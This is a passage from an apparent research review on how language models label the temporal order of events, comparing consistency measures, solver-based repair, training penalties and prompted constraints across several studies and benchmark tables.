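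DeepSeek wrote the wrong number of symbols in 18.3% of its rows, and 77.5% of those rows were off by one symbol. When the models made this error, DeepSeek and Gemini usually wrote too many symbols, while GPT-6-Luna usually wrote too few.

Sakhawat and colleagues wrote the more tolerant parser after seeing the results. It keeps any label that doesn't depend on where the mistake is. In the clinic story, for example, the storm's row should contain a dash and three symbols. If the model writes a dash followed by "before" four times, one "before" is extra, but the labels for the power cut, the evacuation and the reopening are "before" whichever one we remove. If it writes a dash followed by "before, meets, before, before", only the label for the reopening is certain. The parser finds such labels by lining up the row from the left and then from the right, and keeping the cells where the two readings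 agree.

| Model | Rows of the wrong length | Pairs answered, strict → tolerant parser | Accuracy on all pairs, strict → tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.3% | 60.0% → 83.6% | 45.2% → 63.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 33.0% | 48.1% → 87.0% | 35.0% → 58.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 29.5% | 57.7% → 97.9% | 32.8% → 53.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 42.3% | 34.5% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 36.1% |

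Under the strict parser, every model was less accurate than always answering "before", which is right 60.7% of the time. Under the tolerant parser, DeepSeek beat that baseline by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Much of its apparent failure under the strict parser therefore came from miscounting columns. However, the tolerant parser favours long runs of the same symbol, where the two readings always agree, so it probably recovers "before" more easily than rarer labels. DeepSeek's macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, rose only from 0.270 to 0.301.

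The consistency figures may also reflect some formatting mistakes. If a model leaves out one symbol and adds another later in the row, the strict parser accepts the row because it has the right length, but the labels in between are assigned to the wrong events. These shifted labels can look like contradictions. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

The output format made these mistakes more likely. The largest passage needs a grid of 6,084 cells, and half of the labels repeat the other half in reverse. For passages with more than 40 events, 30% of DeepSeek's answers were cut off by the output limit. Asking for each pair once, or for one row at a time, might have produced fewer blanks, but Sakhawat and colleagues tested only the full grid.

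### Overlaps, flashbacks and long stories

All the models did badly on events that partly overlap. None scored above 0.07 F1 on "overlaps" or its converse, while DeepSeek reached 0.65 on "before" and about 0.4 on "contains" and "during". Overlaps make up only 2.5% of pairs, so their scores are less certain than those for common labels.

The usable models' most frequent mistake was misjudging whether the first event ended before or after the second began, which happened in 68% to 74% of their wrong answers. Stories often don't state this, so readers have to infer it from how long such events usually last. DeepSeek chose "before" for 24% of the pairs whose gold label was "overlaps".

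A consistency check can easily miss a timing error, because a model can place the end of a storm an hour too early and still give answers that all fit on one timeline.

Relations with a shared endpoint were also difficult, although less so than overlaps. The two strongest models scored between 0.16 and 0.22 F1 on "meets" and "starts". Sousa and colleagues found a related weakness in the small models they trained to compare endpoints. The training data contained few endpoints that coincide, and the models predicted coincidence with such low confidence that the system never output "meets", "starts" or "finishes".

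Flashbacks caused a different problem. For example, a passage might describe an interview and mention only much later that the job application had been shortlisted in July, before the interview. The prompt usually lists events in the order the story mentions them, so in a flashback the later event usually comes first in both the story and the list. When the story, the list or both gave a pair of events in the order they happened, DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of the before/after pairs it answered. When neither did, DeepSeek was right on 74% and GPT-6-Luna on 71%.

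Gemini's accuracy fell to 37.5% or less whenever the event list put the later event first, even if the story presented the events in chronological order. The model seems to have relied on the list's order, which lowers accuracy without causing cycles. Shuffling the list would be a simple way to test for this.

Passages with many events were also harder. DeepSeek's macro-F1 fell from 0.494 in passages with 8 to 15 events to 0.132 in those with more than 40. Its accuracy on the pairs it answered fell much less, from 82% to 69%, so missing answers account for much of the drop. The number of events predicted the scores, but the number of words made no clear difference once Sakhawat and colleagues controlled for the number of events.

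### What the test can't settle

All five models were small, cheap versions and received the same prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each model once, so a small difference between two models could disappear in a second run. Large differences, such as the one between 0.3% and 37.6% converse violations, are much less likely to be due to chance, but a different prompt or format could still change them.

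The gold labels are also in doubt. Sakhawat and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators on the full collection, so we don't know what score a careful human reader would get. Besides the known errors with "meets", there are 665 pairs where at least four models agreed on a label that differs from the gold one. DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the annotators. The two models may share a bias, or some of the gold labels may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement.

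### Clinical notes and the reward for saying yes

Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024) had already found a gap between consistency and accuracy in *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, which tested five models on 310 hospital discharge summaries. For each pair of events, the model answered five yes-or-no questions about whether the first event was before, after or at the same time as the second, included it, or was included in it. The researchers asked the questions both together in one prompt and one after another in a conversation.

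Kougia and colleagues measured consistency in two ways:

uniqueness = pairs with exactly one "yes" / all pairs

transitivity = triples that obey the composition rules / triples with at least one "yes" for every pair.

The models are now outdated, but the results show how scoring can affect the link between consistency and accuracy.

| Model | Questions asked | Uniqueness | Transitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
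| GPT-3.5 | together | 8.0% | 70.3% | 0.132 |
| GPT-3.5 | one by one | 13.1% | 46.6% | 0.491 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | together | 59.9% | 71.2% | 0.491 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | one by one | 37.6% | 69.0% | 0.576 |
| Llama 2 70B | together | 71.7% | 82.4% | 0.367 |
| Llama 2 70B | one by one | 30.6% | 60.4% | 0.615 |
| Gemma 7B | together | 2.7% | 63.0% | 0.564 |
| Gemma 7B | one by one | 3.8% | 60.0% | 0.401 |
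| PMC-LLaMA 13B | one by one | 33.2% | 60.5% | 0.439 |

Llama 2 was the most consistent of all when it answered the questions together, but its F1 of 0.367 was barely better than the 0.348 from following the order of the text. When it answered the questions one by one, it had the best F1 in the table but was much less consistent. Kougia and colleagues conclude that temporal consistency doesn't always mean correctness.

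That conclusion is right, but the F1 score exaggerates the conflict because it lets a model give several answers for one pair. The only gold labels are before, after and overlap. A useless model that answered "yes" to every question would always include the right label, so its recall would be 100%. Its precision would be one in three if the scorer counts each gold label once, so its F1 would be 0.5, higher than the score for Llama 2's most consistent answers. Gemma came close to this strategy when it answered the questions together. It answered "yes" more than once for 97% of pairs and scored 0.564.

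The uniqueness test also fails answers that are not contradictory. When GPT-3.5 was asked all five questions together, it answered "no" to every one for 89% of pairs, which is better described as an omission. More than one "yes" can also be correct. Kougia and colleagues define "includes" and "is included" so that the events may share endpoints, so two simultaneous events also include each other. A model that answers "yes" to all of these relations follows the definitions but fails the uniqueness test.

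Random labels would score 39% on transitivity, because under these definitions 49 of the 125 ways to label a triple with one relation per pair are consistent. GPT-3.5 scored only slightly above that when it answered the questions one by one. Its 70.3% with the other prompt comes from a small part of the data, because the score leaves out any triple with an unanswered pair.

### Training for consistency

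In *Consistent Discourse-level Temporal Relation Extraction Using Large Language Models*, Fan and Strube (2025) also checked triples. Their consistency rate is the share of triples that obey the rules, among those where the model labelled all three pairs. They tested two Llama models, with and without training, on three collections. These include TDD-Man, which consists of news articles with many widely separated events, and TimeBank, an older news collection. The table shows F1 and consistency for Llama-3.3-70B.

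| Version | TDD-Man | TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | F1 26.8, consistency 76.0% | F1 27.9, consistency 55.5% | F1 76.3, consistency 87.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | F1 51.1, consistency 84.6% | F1 62.2, consistency 46.6% | F1 89.2, consistency 90.3% |
| Full method | F1 57.9, consistency 93.6% | F1 66.0, consistency 87.8% | F1 91.9, consistency 92.7% |

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B started much worse, with an F1 of 16.8 and a consistency of 43.8% on TDD-Man. The full method raised these to 55.3 and 91.3%, close to the larger model's scores.

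Fan and Strube say that a high F1 usually brings high consistency, but that high consistency does not guarantee a high F1. Models that give every pair the same label already show the second point. Fan and Strube's own results on TimeBank include an exception to the first, because ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the F1 but lowered consistency from 55.5% to 46.6%. An F1 of 62 still allows many contradictions. If errors were independent, all three labels of a triple would be right only about 24% of the time (0.62³).

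On MAVEN-ERE, always answering BEFORE gives an F1 of 84.8 and a consistency of 100%. Every trained model in the table was more accurate than this baseline but less consistent. The F1 scores are much higher than the 54.7 that Hu and colleagues reported on the same dataset, because Fan and Strube give the model the related pairs and have it predict only their labels.

Their full method has three parts. The model receives only the passages around the two events and compares the events' starts and ends before naming a relation. It then gets a second round of training on triples where its answers contradicted each other. At test time, the program also gives the model its contradictory answers and prompts it again, without revealing the right labels. The 93.6% is therefore the consistency after a correction step, while the figures of Sakhawat and colleagues are for a model's first answers. The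 two studies also use different label sets and texts, so their results are not a sound basis for ranking their models against each other.

The correction step had little effect on accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B on TDD-Man, it raised consistency from 82.6% to 91.3%, while F1 fell from 55.8 to 55.3. Asking the model again without the second round of training raised consistency only to 84.5%.

Both studies, however, found more errors between events that were closer together in the text. The trained Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on TDD-Man when the events were up to five sentences apart (53% to 57%) than when they were 6 to 17 sentences apart (62% to 66%). Sakhawat and colleagues found more errors between events in the same or neighbouring sentences. They attribute this partly to the finer relations between such events, which are more likely to overlap or touch in time.

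### Asking the question in reverse

A simpler test involves only two events. The researcher asks the model whether the couple married before they moved to Maine, and then whether they married after they moved. Kim and Hwang (2025) used 224 such pairs of questions in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*. They call a pair inconsistent if the model gets at least one answer wrong.

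This measure counts errors that aren't contradictions. If the couple married after the move, a model that answers "yes" to "before" and "no" to "after" is wrong twice but perfectly consistent. The two kinds of failure can be separated with the reported accuracy. Pairs with two wrong answers count twice among the wrong answers but only once in the inconsistency score, so

pairs with both answers wrong = 2 × (100% − accuracy) − inconsistency.

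For GPT-4o, this gives 2 × 13.6 − 20.1 = 7.1%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported inconsistency | One answer wrong | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 39.7% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8% | 36.6% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 20.1% | 12.9% | 7.1% |
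| GPT-4o, opposite question first | 93.8% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

When exactly one of the two answers is wrong, the model has said "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. Two "yes" answers contradict each other, but two "no" answers do so only if one event must have come before the other. Even so, the more accurate models clearly gave fewer of these matching pairs.

The last row shows Kim and Hwang's method. The model first writes the opposite question and answers it, then answers the original question with that exchange in its context. For GPT-4o, pairs with one wrong answer fell from 12.9% to 3.6%, while pairs with two wrong answers fell only from 7.1% to 4.5%. So in more than half of the pairs still counted as inconsistent, the two answers were wrong but agreed with each other. The improvement fits the earlier finding by Eirew and colleagues that GPT-4o contradicted itself less when it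 labelled all the event pairs in one answer.

The questions come from an earlier test in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). That paper reported incoherent behaviour in at least 27.23% of predictions. This is exactly 61 of 224 pairs, so the figure probably uses the same measure and includes some pairs where the model was wrong but consistent.

According to Sakhawat and colleagues, *Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows that models change their answers when someone rephrases a question about order. A contradiction between the answers to two separately worded questions may therefore come from the wording as well as from the model's reading of the story.

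### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering have improved at ordering events, but by less than one might expect from their results in mathematics. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested several of these models without task-specific training. One of its datasets was TDD-Man, with the same 1,500 test pairs and F1 measure that Fan and Strube used, so the scores can be compared directly.

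| Model | F1 on TDD-Man |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (no extended reasoning) | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no training | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 34.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained with the full method | 57.9 |

More reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's score by only 2.3 points, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't built for long reasoning. On questions that require calculating with dates and durations, however, GPT-5-mini got 88% right and GPT-4o-mini 31%. Reasoning evidently helps much more when the numbers are in the text than when the model has to work out the order of events from a story.

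Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels, because a model trained on TDD-Man can learn how its annotators decide between "before" and "includes", while a model without that training has to guess. GPT-5-mini is also no longer current, and the stronger models that Wen and colleagues tested may well do better on TDD-Man.

Li and Carenini did not measure consistency, and no one seems to have published a violation rate for the strongest models of late 2026. Sakhawat and colleagues released their passages and code, so anyone with access to those models could run the same test.

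## Does enforcing consistency make predictions more accurate?

Removing a contradiction can make predictions less accurate. A contradiction means that at least one label is wrong, but changing a correct label can also remove it. Suppose a model labels three events with a cycle of "before", and exactly one of the three labels is wrong. Reversing that label makes all three correct, while reversing either of the others leaves only one correct. Reversing a label at random therefore leaves 1.67 correct labels on average, fewer than the original two. To average more than two, a program has to reverse the incorrect label more than half the time, which requires information besides the contradiction itself.

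### Letting a solver choose

That information usually comes from the model's confidence. Many classifiers output a probability for every possible label, and a program can search for the consistent set of labels with the highest total probability. *Jointly Combining Implicit Constraints Improves Temporal Ordering* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) was among the first papers to do this for the order of events. It used integer linear programming, which finds the best whole-number solution to a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums.

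Let *p*(A before B) be the model's probability for that label, and let *x*(A before B) be 1 if the program chooses the label and 0 if it doesn't. The solver maximises the sum of *x* × *p* over all pairs and labels, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- one label per pair: the *x* values for each pair add up to 1
- converses: *x*(A before B) = *x*(B after A)
- transitivity: *x*(A before B) + *x*(B before C) − *x*(A before C) ≤ 1

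If the program chooses both A before B and B before C, the first two terms of the last constraint add up to 2, so it must also choose A before C. If a composition rule allows several labels for A and C, the constraint subtracts the *x* values of all of them.

In a hypothetical article, a storm (A), a power cut (B) and an evacuation (C) happen in that order. Two models both predict A before B, B before C and C before A. The first gives these labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The second gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, perhaps because the article opens with the evacuation.

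| Label the solver reverses | Resulting order | Total for the first model | Total for the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | impossible | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| A before B | B, C, A | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| B before C | C, A, B | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| C before A | A, B, C | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The other three possible orders require two reversals and never have the highest total. In both cases, the solver reverses the label with the lowest probability. This corrects the first model's mistake. For the second model, the solver reverses a correct label and keeps the wrong one, which increases the number of errors from one to two.

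The solver helps on average if the probabilities are accurate and the three judgements are independent. Under these assumptions, the six possible orders have a combined probability of 0.56 for the first model, and the three that put C before A account for 0.168 of it. Ruling out cycles therefore uses the evidence from the other two labels to lower the probability of C before A from 60% to 30%. If the model is most confident where it is wrong, the same calculation spreads the error to other labels.

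### Five attempts at the whole graph

A chat model usually returns a label without a probability, so Eirew and colleagues ask for all the labels in a document five times with the same prompt and score each label by the share of runs in which it appears. If the model puts the storm before the power cut in three runs and labels the pair "vague" in two, "before" scores 0.6 and "vague" scores 0.4. A solver then finds the consistent set of labels with the highest total score.

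The tests of the method used four sets of news texts. MATRES and TB-Dense have gold labels only for pairs of events in the same or neighbouring sentences, while NT-6 and OmniTemp have them for all pairs of the chosen events. The table shows F1.

| Model and method | MATRES | TB-Dense | NT-6 | OmniTemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single run | 58.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of five runs | 60.1 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 71.0 |
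| GPT-4o, solver with five runs | 63.0 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, single run | 59.0 | 44.4 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority vote of five runs | 61.2 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver with five runs | 66.4 | 49.0 | 64.1 | 79.2 |

The fair comparison is between the solver and the majority vote, since both use five runs. The solver scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 5.2 points. The smallest difference could easily be due to chance, because OmniTemp has only ten test documents and scores varied somewhat from run to run. But eight gains out of eight are good evidence that the solver helps.

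The gain was only weakly related to the number of contradictions. After the majority vote, GPT-4o's labels on NT-6 still contained an average of 305 contradictions per document, and removing them raised F1 by 2.8 points. DeepSeek-R1's labels on MATRES contained 58, and removing them raised F1 by 5.2 points.

Some of the gain may also come from replacing "vague" labels with a definite order. If A is labeled "before" B and B is labeled "before" C, the label for A and C can't be "vague", so the solver often has to replace it. The scoring gives no credit for a correct "vague", which makes such replacements more likely to raise the score. The published scores don't separate these replacements from the cases where the solver reversed a wrong answer.

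Eirew and colleagues also applied the solver to the predictions of a smaller model trained on each dataset. F1 rose from 64.9 to 65.6 on NT-6 and from 78.7 to 80.7 on OmniTemp. The solver didn't improve results on MATRES or TB-Dense, possibly because many contradictions in those datasets involve distant events, whose labels don't count towards the score.

A model can also be about as accurate without enforcement. When DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about one pair of events at a time, its labels on OmniTemp contained 254 contradictions per document, but its F1 was 78.4, close to the 79.2 of the contradiction-free version. On MATRES and TB-Dense, the pairwise answers scored 70.3 and 50.8, both higher than the solver's scores.

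### Deleting links instead of relabelling them

A simpler way to break a cycle is to delete one of its links. Meir and Bar (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Encoder Models Maintain Both High Accuracy and Consistency*, tried this on the predictions of a small trained classifier. Nine of the 20 MATRES test documents contained cycles of "before" and "after" labels, averaging about 77 cycles each. A program deleted one link at a time until no cycles remained. In one version, it deleted the link to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. In the other, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini read the document and picked the link most likely to be wrong.

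Every version removed all the cycles but lowered F1. On MATRES, F1 fell from 80.3 to 74.7 when the program used the classifier's probabilities, to 70.5 when GPT-4o-mini chose the links, and to 67.0 when GPT-4o did. On a second dataset, NarrativeTime, it fell from 52.6 to 52.3, 51.7 and 51.9, respectively.

Deleting a wrong link should raise F1 because it removes a false positive, but deleting a correct link lowers F1 by more. If a deleted link counts as an unanswered pair, a classifier with an F1 of 80 will score lower whenever more than about 40% of the deleted links are correct. All three methods evidently exceeded that share on MATRES. Deletion also can't improve F1 as much as relabelling can, since it never adds a correct answer. In addition, a program that handles one cycle at a time can't look for a single change that would fix many cycles.

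Adding a language model's judgement therefore didn't help here, even though the model had the whole document as input. Meir and Bar had hoped that language models would be useful because they produced fewer cycles in some settings, but their predictions in those settings were often inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini produced no cycles when it generated the whole graph in one answer, but its F1 was only about 16. Across 36 combinations of model and prompt, those with higher F1 tended to have more documents containing cycles (correlation 0.64). Labelling few pairs, or labelling many of them "vague", causes a model both to avoid cycles and to miss correct answers.

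Querying more event pairs can also increase the share of documents with a cycle without changing F1. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 58.4 in two settings that differed only in which pairs were queried. A cycle appeared in 30% of the documents when the queries covered only pairs with gold labels, and in 90% when they also covered other nearby pairs.

### Repair without probabilities

Sakhawat and colleagues tested repair on the grids from their study of five models and 360 narratives. They had no probabilities, because each model filled in each grid once. Their solver looked for a complete, satisfiable grid that matched as many of the model's answers as possible. One version used one answer for each pair, and another also counted the answer in the opposite direction as a second vote.

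Enforcing consistency raised accuracy over all pairs by 5.8 to 13.9 points for the four models with usable output. Almost all of the increase came from filling in pairs that the model had left unanswered. On pairs that the model had answered, the largest change was 2.5 points, for Qwen (from 58.5% to 61.0%), and DeepSeek's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

A solver that must complete the grid will fill some empty cells correctly by luck, so Sakhawat and colleagues compared it with a rule that uses no logic. They left all the answers unchanged and wrote "before" in every empty cell. The table shows the results for three of the models, with two votes per pair for the solver.

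| Model | Accuracy: original → solver | Accuracy with blanks as "before" | Macro-F1: original → solver | Macro-F1 with blanks as "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.452 → 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.270 → 0.278 | 0.284 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.328 → 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.128 → 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.202 → 0.295 | 0.594 | 0.119 → 0.129 | 0.147 |

DeepSeek had left 40% of the cells empty. Judging by the change in accuracy, the solver filled about 35% of them correctly, while writing "before" in all of them was right for about 63%, even though this can create new contradictions. The solver's objective counts only agreement with existing answers, so it does not favor common labels over rare ones in empty cells. A solver that gave common labels a slightly higher score in those cells might do better than either method, but Sakhawat and colleagues did not try this.

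The changes to existing answers were not much better than guesswork. With two votes per pair, between 22% and 55% of the changed answers went from wrong to right, depending on the model. With one vote, the solver corrected 351 of Gemini's answers and made 371 correct ones wrong. More than half of its changes to Gemini's answers replaced one wrong label with another, which can easily happen with 13 labels.

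These results make sense for a solver that doesn't use probabilities. In a cycle of three events, reversing any one of the three labels removes the contradiction, so the solver has no basis for choosing among them. More events can make the error easier to find. If the only mistake in an article with 25 events is a label that puts the last event before the first, any repair that keeps that label requires many more changes, so the solver finds the error without using the model's confidence.

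This works only if the neighbouring labels are correct, and in these grids they often weren't. For pairs that DeepSeek labelled correctly, two of its other correct answers implied the right label 78.1% of the time. For its errors on pairs at least two sentences apart, the figure was only 4.4%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because blanks count as errors and a discarded row removes many neighbouring answers at once. But it suggests that a solver usually lacked the correct answers needed to fix a mistake.

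### Turning rules into a training penalty

Instead of changing a model's answers afterwards, researchers can penalise it for breaking rules during training. Li and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that depends on the model's probabilities. For the transitivity of "before", their method gives

penalty = max(0, log *p*(A before B) + log *p*(B before C) − log *p*(A before C)).

The training program multiplies the sum of the penalties by a weight and adds the result to the usual penalty for disagreeing with gold labels. Suppose a model gives A before B and B before C a probability of 0.9 each, and A before C a probability of 0.3. The penalty is log(0.81/0.3), or about 1. It disappears if the model raises the probability of A before C to 0.81 or lowers the probability of A before B to 0.33, and the formula doesn't determine which change is right.

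Computing the penalty requires no gold labels, so Li and colleagues could apply it to many unlabelled sentences. After this training, BERT broke the rules of natural language inference less often, largely because it predicted "neutral" more often. The share of contradictions it predicted in only one direction fell from 60% to 24%.

Enforcing consistency hardly changed accuracy. On the two standard test sets, a model trained without the rules for the same number of rounds scored 90.3% and 84.0%, and the model trained with them scored 90.2% and 84.2%. When Li and colleagues used only 1% of the gold labels, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 points. They note that with no gold labels, the penalties can push every answer towards "neutral", which satisfies the rules but is useless.

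Haoyu Wang, Muhao Chen and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to events in *Joint Constrained Learning for Event-Event Relation Extraction*. Their model learns temporal and subevent relations together, with penalties for predictions that conflict within or between the two types. According to the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 78.3 for temporal relations on the MATRES dataset and 59.5 for subevents on the HiEve dataset. A later classifier without such penalties scored 80.2 and 57.5. The two systems differ in other ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

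Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of enforcing consistency in their own model by training it with and without the penalties. On MAVEN-ERE, the penalties raised F1 from 54.1 to 55.0 for temporal relations and from 28.9 to 30.3 for subevents. These are averages over five training runs, so the small gains may well be real.

It is less clear that greater consistency caused the gains in accuracy. Huang and colleagues don't report how often either version of their model broke the rules, and their penalty measures rule-breaking poorly because it uses the absolute value where Li and colleagues use the maximum with zero. Suppose a model gives A before B and B before C a probability of 10% each, and A before C a probability of 90%. These predictions don't contradict each other, but the penalty is |log(0.01/0.9)| = 4.5. Huang and colleagues' rule about the storm and the flight cancellations is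 also invalid. The penalties may have helped by making the model learn the two relation types together.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce consistency in a language model is to write the rules in the prompt. Chen and colleagues did this with their 11 constraints on the labels for a single pair of events. In a second method, they showed the model only the constraints that its first answer had violated. In a third, the model wrote its own constraints while reasoning step by step. In a fourth, a program replaced each contradictory answer with a randomly chosen consistent one. Each cell of the table gives F1 on MAVEN-ERE, followed by the inconsistency score.

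| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 29.3; 50.7% | 18.0; 53.3% | 17.0; 54.6% | 13.8; 25.4% |
| All constraints in the prompt | 37.3; 8.3% | 20.8; 30.9% | 19.5; 34.6% | 15.2; 37.6% |
| Only the broken constraints | 33.5; 28.8% | 22.3; 30.2% | 18.3; 38.2% | 15.7; 33.2% |
| Constraints written by the model | 32.3; 13.7% | 25.3; 37.9% | 21.5; 18.9% | 14.9; 21.7% |
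| Random consistent answer | 17.0; 0% | 14.0; 0% | 12.0; 0% | 9.8; 0% |

For GPT-4, the full list of constraints raised F1 by 8 points and removed most of the conflicts, one of the largest improvements from any method in this area. But accuracy and consistency don't always improve together, since the same list raised Vicuna's F1 by 1.4 points and made its answers less consistent. Both models are now old.

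The constraints may have helped by giving the model new information about how the annotators labelled the data, since many of them are conventions of the dataset. Worked examples can provide similar information. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 24.5 with ten examples and no constraints, which was higher than its score with one example and the full list of constraints. Five examples together with the constraints gave 25.7.

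Some of the gain may not come from the content of the constraints. In the pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT irrelevant constraints after its first answer, and its F1 on MAVEN-ERE also rose. That test was small, but it shows that the main experiment needed a similar control, which it lacked.

When Chen and colleagues pointed out broken constraints over several rounds, GPT-3.5's answers became steadily more consistent, while its F1 stayed about the same. Fan and Strube's correction step for temporal relations had much the same result.

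Choosing a random consistent answer removed every conflict and made all of these models much less accurate on MAVEN-ERE. The fire and the collapse, which ChatGPT had labelled SIMULTANEOUS and CAUSE, show why. The program chooses between four replacements:

- SIMULTANEOUS with no causal relation
- OVERLAP and CAUSE
- BEFORE and CAUSE
- no relation of any type

If the gold labels are BEFORE and CAUSE, the original answer has one correct label. The four replacements have zero, one, two and zero correct labels, an average of 0.75. The last replacement was always wrong in this test, because Chen and colleagues had excluded pairs with no relation. GPT-4's drop from 29.3 to 17.0 is therefore partly a result of how they built the list of replacements. A program that used the model's confidence could have done better.

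Finally, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B on the 6,776 questions generated from their rules, which include no news or encyclopedia text. Without constraints in the prompt, Llama-2's F1 on MAVEN-ERE rose from 17.0 to 19.0, and its inconsistency fell from 54.6% to 45.8%. Vicuna's F1 rose from 13.8 to 15.3. When the models wrote their own constraints, fine-tuning raised Llama-2's F1 from 21.5 to 26.4. With the full list of constraints in the prompt, fine-tuning added only 0.7 points.

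The training questions are mostly about chains of events, while the test is about single pairs, so the gain doesn't come from correcting transitivity violations in the test articles. The models also improved by one to six points on two general logic tests, which suggests that they learned something broader, such as how to apply stated rules or answer in the expected format. Training on an equal number of unrelated reasoning questions would help show which.

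### When enforcement adds information

A transitivity rule can only pass information from some labels to others and adds no facts about the article. A repair is therefore likely to be right when most labels around an error are correct, or when the model gave the error a lower confidence than the labels around it. Random errors often meet these conditions. Repeated runs help because a random error in one run is unlikely to recur in most of the others, and the solver can then rank each label by the share of runs that produced it.

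A misreading is much harder to repair. If a model mistakes a flashback for the latest event in the story, it may put that event after all the others in every run. The labels then fit on a timeline and the vote is unanimous, so a solver has nothing to change. DeepSeek's results in Sakhawat and colleagues' test came close to this. A quarter of its answers were wrong, but so few contradicted each other that repair barely changed its accuracy on answered pairs.

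Repairing the labels can still be worthwhile because, as Meir and Bar point out, a program can't produce a timeline from labels that contain a cycle. A hospital that wants a timeline of a patient's treatment therefore needs some form of repair, even if it slightly reduces accuracy. It makes sense to keep the original labels too, because every repaired document has zero violations, however accurately the model labeled it, and a human checker can't tell from the repaired labels which events originally had contradictory ones.

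## What violations show about a model's understanding

Wei and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from the contradictions in GPT-3.5's labels. They wrote that language models tend to violate transitivity and follow prompts inconsistently, and that both suggest a potential lack of reasoning ability and an inaccurate understanding of the task. This inference would be useful if it held, because researchers could then test whether a model understands a text without knowing the right answers themselves.

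When a model's labels break a valid transitivity rule, at least one label is wrong. The argument from such violations is that a model that understood the labels and could reason about them would not have produced that combination, so this model lacks understanding or the ability to reason.

Even without gold labels, a transitivity violation proves that at least one of the model's labels is wrong, provided the rule fits the dataset's definitions and the model used each label and each event in the same sense throughout. But the violation doesn't show which labels are wrong or why the model produced them, and any conclusion about the model's understanding depends on why it produced them.

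According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 failed to learn the transitivity rules from the examples in the prompt, which were annotated articles or two-sentence excerpts. The prompt did not state any rule. GPT-3.5 could have learned from ordinary English that "before" is transitive, but it had to learn from the examples that the annotators also list relations that follow from others. A two-sentence excerpt contains few chains that would show this convention. A model that has learned the rule but not the convention will leave out implied relations, which seems to be most of what GPT-3.5 did. Missing the convention doesn't explain the cases where GPT-3.5 reversed an implied relation, and those are the only real violations.

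The prompt failures, such as listing events that were not in the text, are better evidence than cycles that a model misunderstands the task, since a model can write a cycle while following every formatting instruction. The two kinds of failure may also have different causes.

### Six explanations for one cycle

Suppose a model predicts that a storm came before a power cut, the power cut before an evacuation, and the evacuation before the storm. These predictions have at least six possible explanations, each with a different test.

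| Possible explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the rule | Give it two relations between unnamed events and ask what follows | It gets this wrong even without a story |
| It has the rule but answers each pair in isolation | Put its earlier answers in the prompt | Violations become rarer |
| It misreads the text | Replace the story with start and end dates | Errors and violations become rarer |
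| It reads the labels differently from the annotators | Ask in plain words which event started or ended first | The answers fit together |
| It loses track of the output format | Ask for the same labels in a simpler format | Violations become rarer |
| The text is vague | Have several people label the same pairs | They disagree about those pairs too |

The tests overlap somewhat. Dates remove both vagueness and the need to read a story, so a researcher who uses them also needs human readers to tell those two explanations apart. More than one explanation can be true of the same cycle.

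Some violations clearly occur because the model labels each pair in isolation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third as often when Eirew and colleagues had it label all pairs in one answer as when they asked about each pair separately. But isolation can't fully explain GPT-3.5's cycles, because Wei and colleagues included its earlier answers in the prompt. Confusion about labels and format also causes some violations, as when human annotators treated "meets" as transitive and models wrote one symbol too many in a row.

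Vagueness is the most interesting case, because it can produce a cycle even if the model reasons perfectly about each pair. Suppose an article leaves three orders open, and each is equally likely given the text:

- storm, power cut, evacuation
- power cut, evacuation, storm
- evacuation, storm, power cut

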